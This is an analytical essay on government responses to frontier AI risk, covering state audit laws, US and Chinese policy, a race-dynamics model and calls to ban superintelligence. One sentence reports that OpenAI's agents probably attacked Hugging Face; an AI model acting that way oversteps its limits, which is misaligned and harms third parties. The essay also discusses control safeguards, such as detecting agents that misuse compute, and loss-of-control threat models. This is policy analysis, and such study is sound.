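Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law largely follows California's and New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither of those states requires such an audit, and that the Illinois requirement will not begin until January 2028. The auditors will check compliance, including whether companies meet their own safety commitments, so an audit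 could expose a company that breaks its commitments, but a company with a weak plan could still pass. Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups warned about liability, unclear standards and harm to open-source developers.

Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three state laws are. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework". The second description fits better here. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three states cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, impose heavier duties on developers with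 over $500 million in annual revenue and define catastrophic risk almost identically. Congress has passed no comparable law, and the Trump administration has tried to override the states.

### Scientists and the United Nations

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. More than 100 experts, chaired by Bengio, published its second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February. They judged that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems began to speed up AI research. They judged that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant skills, such as working autonomously.

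The governments that supported the report have therefore been told in writing about a possible intelligence explosion, by experts they helped to choose. This is much stronger exposure to the idea than a lecture at a NASA symposium. But governments could support the report without accepting its findings, and the experts made no policy recommendations, so no government has to respond.

The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, with Britain in the chair. The secretary-general, António Guterres, said that AI's creators had warned of catastrophic and existential risks. Altman and Amodei briefed the council on 23 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the heads of AI firms had told the council that the technology could be a risk to all.

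A Security Council briefing creates no obligations. The council is the only body discussed here that can pass resolutions binding every member state, but the United States and China can each veto them. In August 2025 the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, set up a 40-member scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI. It limited both to non-military uses, and the panel may inform policy but not prescribe it.

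### What happens when AI does the research?

Leading companies already use AI for part of their research. The table compares what each measure would require as AI's share of that work grows.

| Measure | Trigger | Duty | Maximum penalty | Effect when AI automates AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British AI Security Institute | A company's consent | None | None | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A risk threshold that each company sets | Hold back a model that exceeds it | None | Depends on the threshold |
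| EU AI Act and code of practice | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Assess and reduce risks; report incidents and, for signatories, the use of AI to develop AI | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Signatories assess and report it; they must not proceed if they find the risk unacceptable |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents and risks from internal use | $1 million per violation | Developers report it only if they see a catastrophic risk |
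| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million | Much as in California |
| Illinois, SB 315, from 2027 | As in California | Similar to California's, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Much as in California |
| International AI Safety Report and Security Council briefing | None | None | None | None |

Automating research does not by itself trigger any of these measures. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) rightly count both SB 53 and the European code among the legal frameworks that address loss of control. But both rely on companies to foresee the harm, and companies may not be able to do that for a process that changes its own speed.

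*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include scientists at American and Chinese institutions, proposes a more direct trigger. Four safeguards would apply once AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. Developers would have to keep understanding how they train and test their systems, detect agents that misuse computing power (for example, by starting an unauthorised training run), quickly tell their government about any catastrophic risk that emerges, and prevent people or AI systems from stealing critical software. European law already covers much of the safeguard against theft and part of the duty to report risks. It has no close equivalent to the requirement to detect misuse of computing power, though a company might adopt such a safeguard to reduce the risk of losing control of its AI.

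### Too early or too weak?

Critics who find such rules premature point out that nobody yet knows how to measure the danger. This objection has some merit against rules that take effect at a fixed threshold. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much research Claude leads, and another company could count the same work differently. If a law required costly safeguards once AI led, say, 50% of a company's research, companies would have a reason to report a figure just below that.

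The objection is much weaker against a duty to report, because regulators need reports to learn what to measure. The existing laws also apply to very few companies and mostly let them choose their own methods, so a mistaken test can be replaced without a new law. The small open-source developers that the trade groups worried about rarely train with 10^26 operations and have far less than $500 million in revenue.

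Critics who find the rules too weak can point to the penalties. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, but only up to $1 million for a violation in California, which might be too little to deter it. But a company that breaks the state laws also risks its reputation, and the laws protect employees who report a danger to the authorities. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter suggests that some insiders would speak up.

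The thresholds could also become outdated if AI systems speed up AI research, which is the process they should catch. If those systems made training ten times more efficient, a developer could use 10^25 operations to build a model as capable as one that now takes 10^26, and fall below the states' threshold. This gap matters more for developers a few months behind the leading companies, which would probably stay above the threshold because they would use the extra efficiency to build stronger models.

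The speed of progress is a harder problem for these rules. Large developers in California normally report on internal risks every three months, and signatories of the European code must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Chan and colleagues think research could run at ten times its recent pace under certain assumptions. Three months would then contain two and a half years of progress at the old rate, and six months would contain five years. The European code partly allows for this by requiring a company to update its report sooner if a model's capabilities change materially. But if the model were unreleased, the company would be the first to know about the change, and perhaps nobody else would know for some time.

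## How have Washington and Beijing weighed the danger against losing a race?

Both governments have acknowledged in official documents that AI could escape human control, but neither has agreed to slow down in response. American officials usually cite China as the reason. Chinese officials say that every country has an equal right to develop the technology, and they object to foreign attempts to hold back China's development.

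### Washington before 2025

At a White House press briefing on 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News quoted Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth would die unless AI development stopped. He asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The journalists in the room laughed at the deadpan question, so their laughter is poor evidence of what the administration believed. Jean-Pierre remarked on Doocy's delivery and said the government was working on a common approach to AI's risks and opportunities.

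Seven months later, on 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. According to the Associated Press, he had recently watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, and his aide Bruce Reed said it had given Biden more to worry about. The order covered models that might evade human control through deception, among others. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, how they protected it from theft and how it had performed in safety tests, but it gave officials no power to stop a model.

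Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 came closer to describing Good's loop. It directed the American AI Safety Institute to test at least two leading models, with the developers' consent, for several dangerous abilities, including the ability to automate the development of other models with such abilities. The memorandum did not cover a series of machines, each building a better one.

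The following month the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, put AGI first among its recommendations. It asked Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The programme would give AI, cloud and data centre companies multi-year contracts, and their equipment would get the highest priority in defence procurement. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That is closer to superintelligence than to the usual meaning of AGI.

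The commission assumed that China was already racing towards the same goal. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. The journalist Garrison Lovely found hardly any evidence in the report that China was racing. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also less encouraging than the commissioners intended. That project began as a race against Germany, but it continued after American investigators learned in late 1944 that the Germans had never come close to building a bomb. Congress has not set up the programme that the commission wanted.

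### The turn to competition

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he made it American policy to maintain and extend the country's global dominance in AI. In February Vice President J. D. Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not safety, and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

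Vance knew more about the danger than the speech suggests. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In it, automated AI research causes an intelligence explosion within a few years, and in one of its two endings a race between America and China leads to human extinction. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if it had to. Vance did not dismiss the danger, but he said he didn't know, because if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

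David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion in an August 2025 social media post, writing that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He said they had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence, whereas the leading models were closely matched. Although the post was not a government assessment, it is the clearest judgement of an intelligence explosion by anyone in Trump's White House at the time. Sacks was right that the models were closely matched, but this doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because a runaway lead would appear only once AI did much of the research. Anthropic's figures suggest that AI was not yet doing so in 2025.

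The administration's main policy statement, *Winning the Race*, appeared in July 2025. The White House's later summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), highlights the plan's call to find and remove rules that hinder American leadership. The plan also acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, and presented this mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other areas where mistakes can kill people. It called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and for government tests of the risks to national security.

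Two more orders followed at the end of the year. The Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes America as "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. The order repeated the commission's comparison with the Manhattan Project but set a different objective. The Department of Energy was to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform on which AI could test hypotheses and automate experiments in fields such as energy and materials. Speeding up materials research is not the same as racing for AGI, though some of the same computers and methods could serve both. The second order, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), targeted state laws, which Trump considered a handicap in the same race.

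### Voluntary checks

By the summer of 2026 the administration was paying more attention to what the newest models could do. The order that Trump signed on 2 June, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a procedure in several steps:

1. Government agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems.
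2. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get it early, so that hospitals, banks and utilities can repair their systems first.

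The order says that nothing in this procedure authorises a mandatory licence or permit. Officials can learn a lot from 30 days with a model, and the NSA is well qualified to judge hacking skills. But a model that was excellent at AI research and only average at hacking would not qualify for the procedure. The 30 days are also counted back from release to outsiders, so a developer could spend months using a model to build its successor before the procedure began.

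Within two days of Amodei's 12 September call for a slower pace, Trump wrote in response that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. On 23 September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, according to Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. That weekend Trump said the country was not going to put on the brakes.

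A president can act as the guardrail only if he finds out in time. The June order let the companies decide whether to tell him, and its test was for a different danger from the acceleration Amodei had described.

Trump did not ignore the subject, however. On 29 September he had nearly two dozen technology leaders to lunch to discuss AI's risks. That day he and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) lists four layers of control that the accord asks of every company training and deploying frontier models:

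- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives their reports and makes sure that problems are fixed

The accord is voluntary, though it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" eventually. A signatory that ignored it could still face a lawsuit for deceptive practices, or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if it had misled investors. The accord goes further than the June order in one respect, because its controls apply during training. Its layers check each model, but none limits how quickly one model may follow another.

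### The renaming of AI

On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in everything from letters to websites, as far as the law permits. The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term a 2021 statute's definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, including a spam filter.

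The order is weak evidence that the president believes in superintelligence. Its statement of purpose praises systems that "amplify human ingenuity" but doesn't mention machines that surpass people or design their successors. The likelier motive is public relations. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. In late November, just after Trump announced that the SEC would make the term mandatory, Bloomberg called the renaming an attempt to repair the technology's image (carried in The Straits Times as *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term*, 2026). A binding rule would probably require a long procedure, and opponents could challenge it as compelled speech.

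The new vocabulary has already made official statements harder to interpret. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States was "the world leader in superintelligence" and that "Americans invented SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). In the older sense of the word, he would have been claiming credit for something nobody has built. Anyone searching federal papers written after September 2026 for concern about superintelligence will find many documents about ordinary software.

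One provision that could still matter gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects the capabilities the order describes, along with any changes to existing statutes. No report that he delivered the proposal has come to light, but the order doesn't require anyone to publish it, so he may have met the deadline. Only Congress could put the definition into law. A definition that separated the most capable systems from the rest would give legislators something to regulate, while a broader one would apply a once-specific term to even more software.

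Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" and on 4 October chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The Force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its report is due around early February 2027. Clayton oversees the agencies best placed to learn how far foreign projects have got, so if he asks the Force to assess an intelligence explosion, it could do so better than any earlier American body.

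The Justice Department's own task force, announced on 5 November, will be the department's main contact with the Force, but it has a different focus. Its founding memorandum, quoted in Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), concentrates on misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. A system that nobody is controlling doesn't fit easily into a department organised to prosecute offenders. The task force will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

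### What Beijing has written

Chinese officials have described loss of control more openly than American ones. In 2021 a government committee issued ethical norms that required AI to stay under human control. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which lists the risk that AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from people. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. The framework is official guidance for companies and regulators, not law. It covers AI escaping human control but does not describe AI designing better AI.

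None of these documents proposes slowing down. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, gave the official reasoning at Davos in January 2025, when he said that a driver cannot confidently press the accelerator without knowing that the brakes work. On this reasoning, safety measures are meant to let China develop AI faster. Ding also warned against disorderly competition between countries. The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, says all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and condemns the use of technological monopolies and unilateral measures to obstruct others. From that standpoint, a slowdown led by the United States, which is ahead and is withholding its chips, looks like a way to keep its lead.

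Xi still held this position in July 2026. He told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", urged countries to use open-source models and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", The Daily Jagran reports. Releasing models openly addresses the complaint about monopoly, but it would make a later slowdown harder, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

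Whether China is racing for AGI at all is disputed. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that answers questions on any subject. Some company leaders have stated the aim explicitly. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said its goal is AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told a conference that AGI was only a starting point and that the goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself. Alibaba was investing about $53 billion over three years.

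The Chinese government's plans focus more on applications. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi told officials to orient AI development strongly towards applications. The "AI Plus" policy of that August measures success by use, and aims to spread AI agents and smart devices through 90% of the economy's main sectors by 2030. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence of a Chinese state project to reach superintelligence first, and that American talk of a race could bring one about.

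The published record suggests that the Chinese state is mainly pursuing applications of AI, while several Chinese companies are pursuing AGI. A shortage of advanced chips would give the government reason to favour applications whatever it believed about superintelligence, so its priorities might change if it had more chips. The published record would also not show a secret project. But American officials who say that the Chinese state is racing for superintelligence have so far mostly cited the ambitions of companies as evidence.

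### A dialogue and an incident channel

American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, but announced no result. Trump and Xi discussed it when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. At the second meeting they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up an AI safety channel that the two governments could use if something went wrong. The White House said they had also agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's statement the next day referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

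An incident channel helps to contain accidents. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But Washington might not have an explanation in time. OpenAI took about a week to find out that its own agents had probably carried out July's attack on Hugging Face, and until then American officials would have had nothing to report. The channel would also give little warning of an intelligence explosion, which might not cause any incident until late in the process.

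At the November meeting in Shenzhen, the two sides added the oral understanding that people should take part in military decisions. The Chinese news agency Xinhua said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Unlike the American account, Xi's reported words are not confined to the armed forces, but they are much less specific. Axios had reported that the next exchange under the dialogue was due by November, and it is unclear whether this meeting counted.

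The other known details of the hour-long meeting mostly concern trade and technology. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm encounter during a dispute over chips. Three days earlier the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent, the treasury secretary, said afterwards that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the best that China could buy under licence. He called the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

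In Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", and said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### The case for putting the race first

The case against pausing alone assumes that an intelligence explosion is possible and that a few months' lead could grow into a decisive one. A country that paused while its rival continued would leave the outcome to that rival without preventing the explosion. Americans who fear China's one-party state can reasonably think that the result would be permanent. Washington also could not rely on a promise from Beijing, because neither side yet has a good way to check what the other does inside its data centres.

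A lead also has practical uses. The country that gets the strongest models first can use them to repair its own networks before others attack, which is the purpose of the June order. It can set the terms of any later agreement. It can also slow down near the end, when caution matters most, without falling behind, which a country level with its rival can't do. Export controls make this strategy more attractive because they slow the rival without delaying the country's own laboratories. And if the sceptics are right and no explosion comes, the country that raced will at least have the stronger economy.

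### The case against it

Winning the race is useful only if the winner can control what it has built. If nobody knows how to do that, whichever country finishes first will only lose control sooner. Racing makes this outcome more likely because developers save time largely by testing less. A company in a hurry may also leave its model's weights open to theft, which would let a rival catch up without doing the work.

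The United States may be partly responsible for the race. In 1962, White House staff feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in cybernetics, but the supposed lead turned out to be a slow computer in a Moscow high school. If American officials announce a race for superintelligence on thin evidence, they may persuade Chinese leaders to start one.

The argument from urgency is also hard to reconcile with the administration's own claims. Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in its effort to build its own chips. An equal lead in AI would let the United States spend an extra year on safety and still be first, but the lead in chips may not carry over. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. With a seven-month lead, the United States could pause for six weeks but not for a year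 without falling behind.

### Where the two cases divide

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this kind of contest in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). They scored a safe victory as 1, a catastrophe as 0 and a rival's safe victory as something in between, depending on how hostile the competitors are to each other. A simplified version with two countries shows what the disagreement depends on. Let v be the value that Washington puts on a safe Chinese victory. The expected value for Washington is then:

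U = P(US wins) · P(US keeps control) + v · P(China wins) · P(China keeps control)

Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer has a 90% chance of keeping control of its AI and one that races has a 70% chance. Suppose also that each country has an even chance of being first if both behave alike, but that a country racing alone has an 80% chance.

| Value of a safe Chinese victory (v) | American choice | If China is careful | If China races |
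|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as bad as catastrophe | Careful | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 0, as bad as catastrophe | Race | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 0.5, halfway | Careful | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 0.5, halfway | Race | 0.65 | 0.53 |

If Washington thinks a Chinese victory is as bad as losing control altogether, it does better by racing, whatever China does. If Beijing thinks the same of an American victory, both race and each ends up with 0.35, instead of the 0.45 each would have had if both had been careful. An agreement to be careful would benefit both, but each would be tempted to break it.

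If a Chinese victory is half as bad as catastrophe, racing is still the best choice when the other side races, but being careful is slightly better when the other side is careful. An agreement to be careful could therefore hold without penalties, as long as each country could verify that the other was keeping it.

Vance's remark about enslavement implies that v is close to zero. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that "we are never going to have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge, which would imply a much higher value, although a polite remark at a summit is weak evidence of his considered judgement. No published American document compares the two outcomes, and without such a comparison officials cannot say how much danger is worth accepting to be first.

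In the original model, Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger can increase when competitors know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that learns it is only just behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions. Talks between Washington and Beijing would therefore not necessarily reduce the danger, and it would be safer for the two sides to exchange information about safeguards than about how close each has come to superintelligence.

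### What the November elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. At least seven Republican Senate seats had changed hands by the next morning, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). From January 2027 the party will control committees and hearings, and will be able to subpoena testimony. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects oversight to come first. Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, and will then be able to back such requests with subpoenas.

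Passing laws is harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, gave early projections of up to 56 Democratic senators and 261 Democratic representatives. With those numbers, Democrats would need four Republican senators to pass a bill, and eleven Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to enact it over Trump's veto. Democrats also disagree among themselves about whether to license AI companies, make them liable for harm or tax them.

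Hashim nevertheless predicts that Congress will pass a strong bill in early 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, and that Trump might sign it. He reasons that Republicans will be more willing to defy the president after such a defeat, that the companies are softening their opposition and that Trump hates losing. National Law Review says comprehensive legislation may have to wait until after the 2028 presidential election unless there is a major incident. This more cautious forecast looks more likely, since Trump repeated his opposition to regulation in Shenzhen two weeks after the vote. The easiest way to pass a bill would be to attach it to the yearly defence act, which presidents are reluctant to veto.

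The elections change policy towards China much less. Tighter export controls on chips are among the measures most likely to win support from both parties, so the new Congress may demand more safety at home while trying to keep China further behind.

Voters may have done more than elected politicians to slow the race. Hashim reports that more than 30 local ballot measures to restrict data centres passed on the same day. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Most of the opposition is about electricity prices and jobs rather than superintelligence, but fewer data centres would also mean less computing power for an intelligence explosion.

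## Who in the establishment has called for it not to be built?

In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed giving up whole lines of research, including work that might lead to machines more intelligent than people. Since then former generals, ministers and presidential advisers have signed calls to prohibit superintelligence. In September 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill to ban it, but no government has adopted such a ban.

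### Joy's case for giving up research

Joy had helped to found Sun and co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee (Karin, 2000), so he was hard to dismiss as an outsider. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three might produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but a robot or germ that multiplies could get out of control. He also thought knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the new technologies, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information.

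Joy expected computers to be about a million times as powerful by 2030, which he thought might make an intelligent robot possible. He thought it was then "only a small step" to a robot that could make evolved copies of itself. This is close to Good's loop, in which each generation of machines designs a cleverer one, but Joy was more worried about machines multiplying and displacing people.

Joy considered defences but rejected them as too dangerous. An artificial immune system against runaway nanomachines might itself attack living things, and he thought shields against the other technologies would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. The only alternative he saw was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

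His precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions. He wrote that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are then easy for others to copy, so the United States was safer without them. Treaties against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 confirmed the choice.

The precedent is weaker than Joy made it look. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme, which the convention had no inspectors to detect. President Nixon gave up a weapon that his armed forces could do without because they had nuclear ones. A government that expects superintelligence to bring wealth and military dominance would give up far more by not building it. But the United States did renounce a weapon while its main rival cheated, and suffered no known harm as a result.

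### The replies, and what Congress did

Joy dated his alarm to a 1998 conversation with Ray Kurzweil. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that the dangers were real but disagreed about how much to give up. He argued that nobody could stop nanotechnology as a field, because it comes from countless separate efforts to make things smaller, and that a broad ban would leave the expertise to the least responsible people. He did accept "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline against building devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment. A ban on superintelligence that left other AI alone would be closer to this than to Joy's proposal.

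In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that Joy had overlooked how society shapes technology. They recalled that futurists in the 1950s had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, but that protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties had then greatly slowed the industry. They expected similar forces to restrain the new technologies. They also thought worries about robots were premature because robots could not learn in any significant way.

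Machine learning has since made that last judgement out of date. Their argument about society has held up better, but it is not a reason to ignore people like Joy, whose warnings help set those forces in motion. The argument also assumes that society will have time to react. Opposition to nuclear power grew after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but an intelligence explosion might not give society a first accident to learn from.

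In a 2003 act, Congress authorised nearly $3.7 billion over four years for a nanotechnology programme, according to The Scientist's *US Congress OKs nanotech bill*. Congress listed American leadership and faster commercial use among the programme's aims. It also made the dangers Joy had described subjects for study, along with "the development of defensive technologies", the approach he had rejected.

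### From a six-month pause to an indefinite prohibition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. According to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*), more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response, and Musk founded xAI the same year.

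The institute's second appeal, in October 2025, was much shorter. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" both of the following:

1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
2. "strong public buy-in"

The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

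The 2025 statement is stricter than the 2023 letter in that its prohibition could last forever if scientists never agree, while the letter's pause could have ended after six months even if no one had learned anything. But the statement is milder in its effect on current work, since a company could accept the prohibition and still train its next model, as long as it denied that the model would be superintelligent. The pause would have stopped work already planned. The signatories of the 2025 statement also do not say who would judge whether scientists agree, or which public has to consent.

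Early on, Turning Point USA, a conservative group, counted more than 29,000 signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later counted over 50,000, with five Nobel laureates among them, and the institute's own page has shown 71,390. The signatories who had held real power include:

- Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff
- Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser
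- Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland
- Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist
- Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple, and Richard Branson, founder of the Virgin Group

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with the celebrities, but the signatures of Mullen and Rice are better evidence that the idea had reached people experienced in weighing national security threats. Both had left office, so neither could act for the government. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI did not sign.

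### Politicians and churchmen

In March 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced a bill for a moratorium on building AI data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. A draft from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quotes both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. The bill went to the commerce committee (U.S. Senate, 2026), and Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026) lists no cosponsors.

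Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, went further on 23 September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause "advanced" AI development until a new cabinet department had set rules. According to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, people who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

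Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement. That makes it one of the few legislative proposals anywhere to address Good's loop directly. Employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher, who said "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican Congress of the time.

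Most legislators who want action are asking for something milder than a ban. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that earlier that month ten House members from both parties had urged their leaders to speed up bills on AI oversight. But in November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and said it could not wait until 2027.

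Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who signed the 2025 statement, briefed Congress in September 2026. Common Dreams later reported his warning that legislators had "maybe a year" left to act. The warning does not specify which law they should pass. Sanders cited Hinton's concern when he asked the new Democratic majority for a ban, but a supporter of mandatory testing could equally cite it.

By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, had backed a campaign by the pressure group ControlAI. They said superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, but they asked for binding regulation of the most powerful systems rather than a ban. A backbencher later introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but ministers would not back it, and such bills rarely become law without the government's help.

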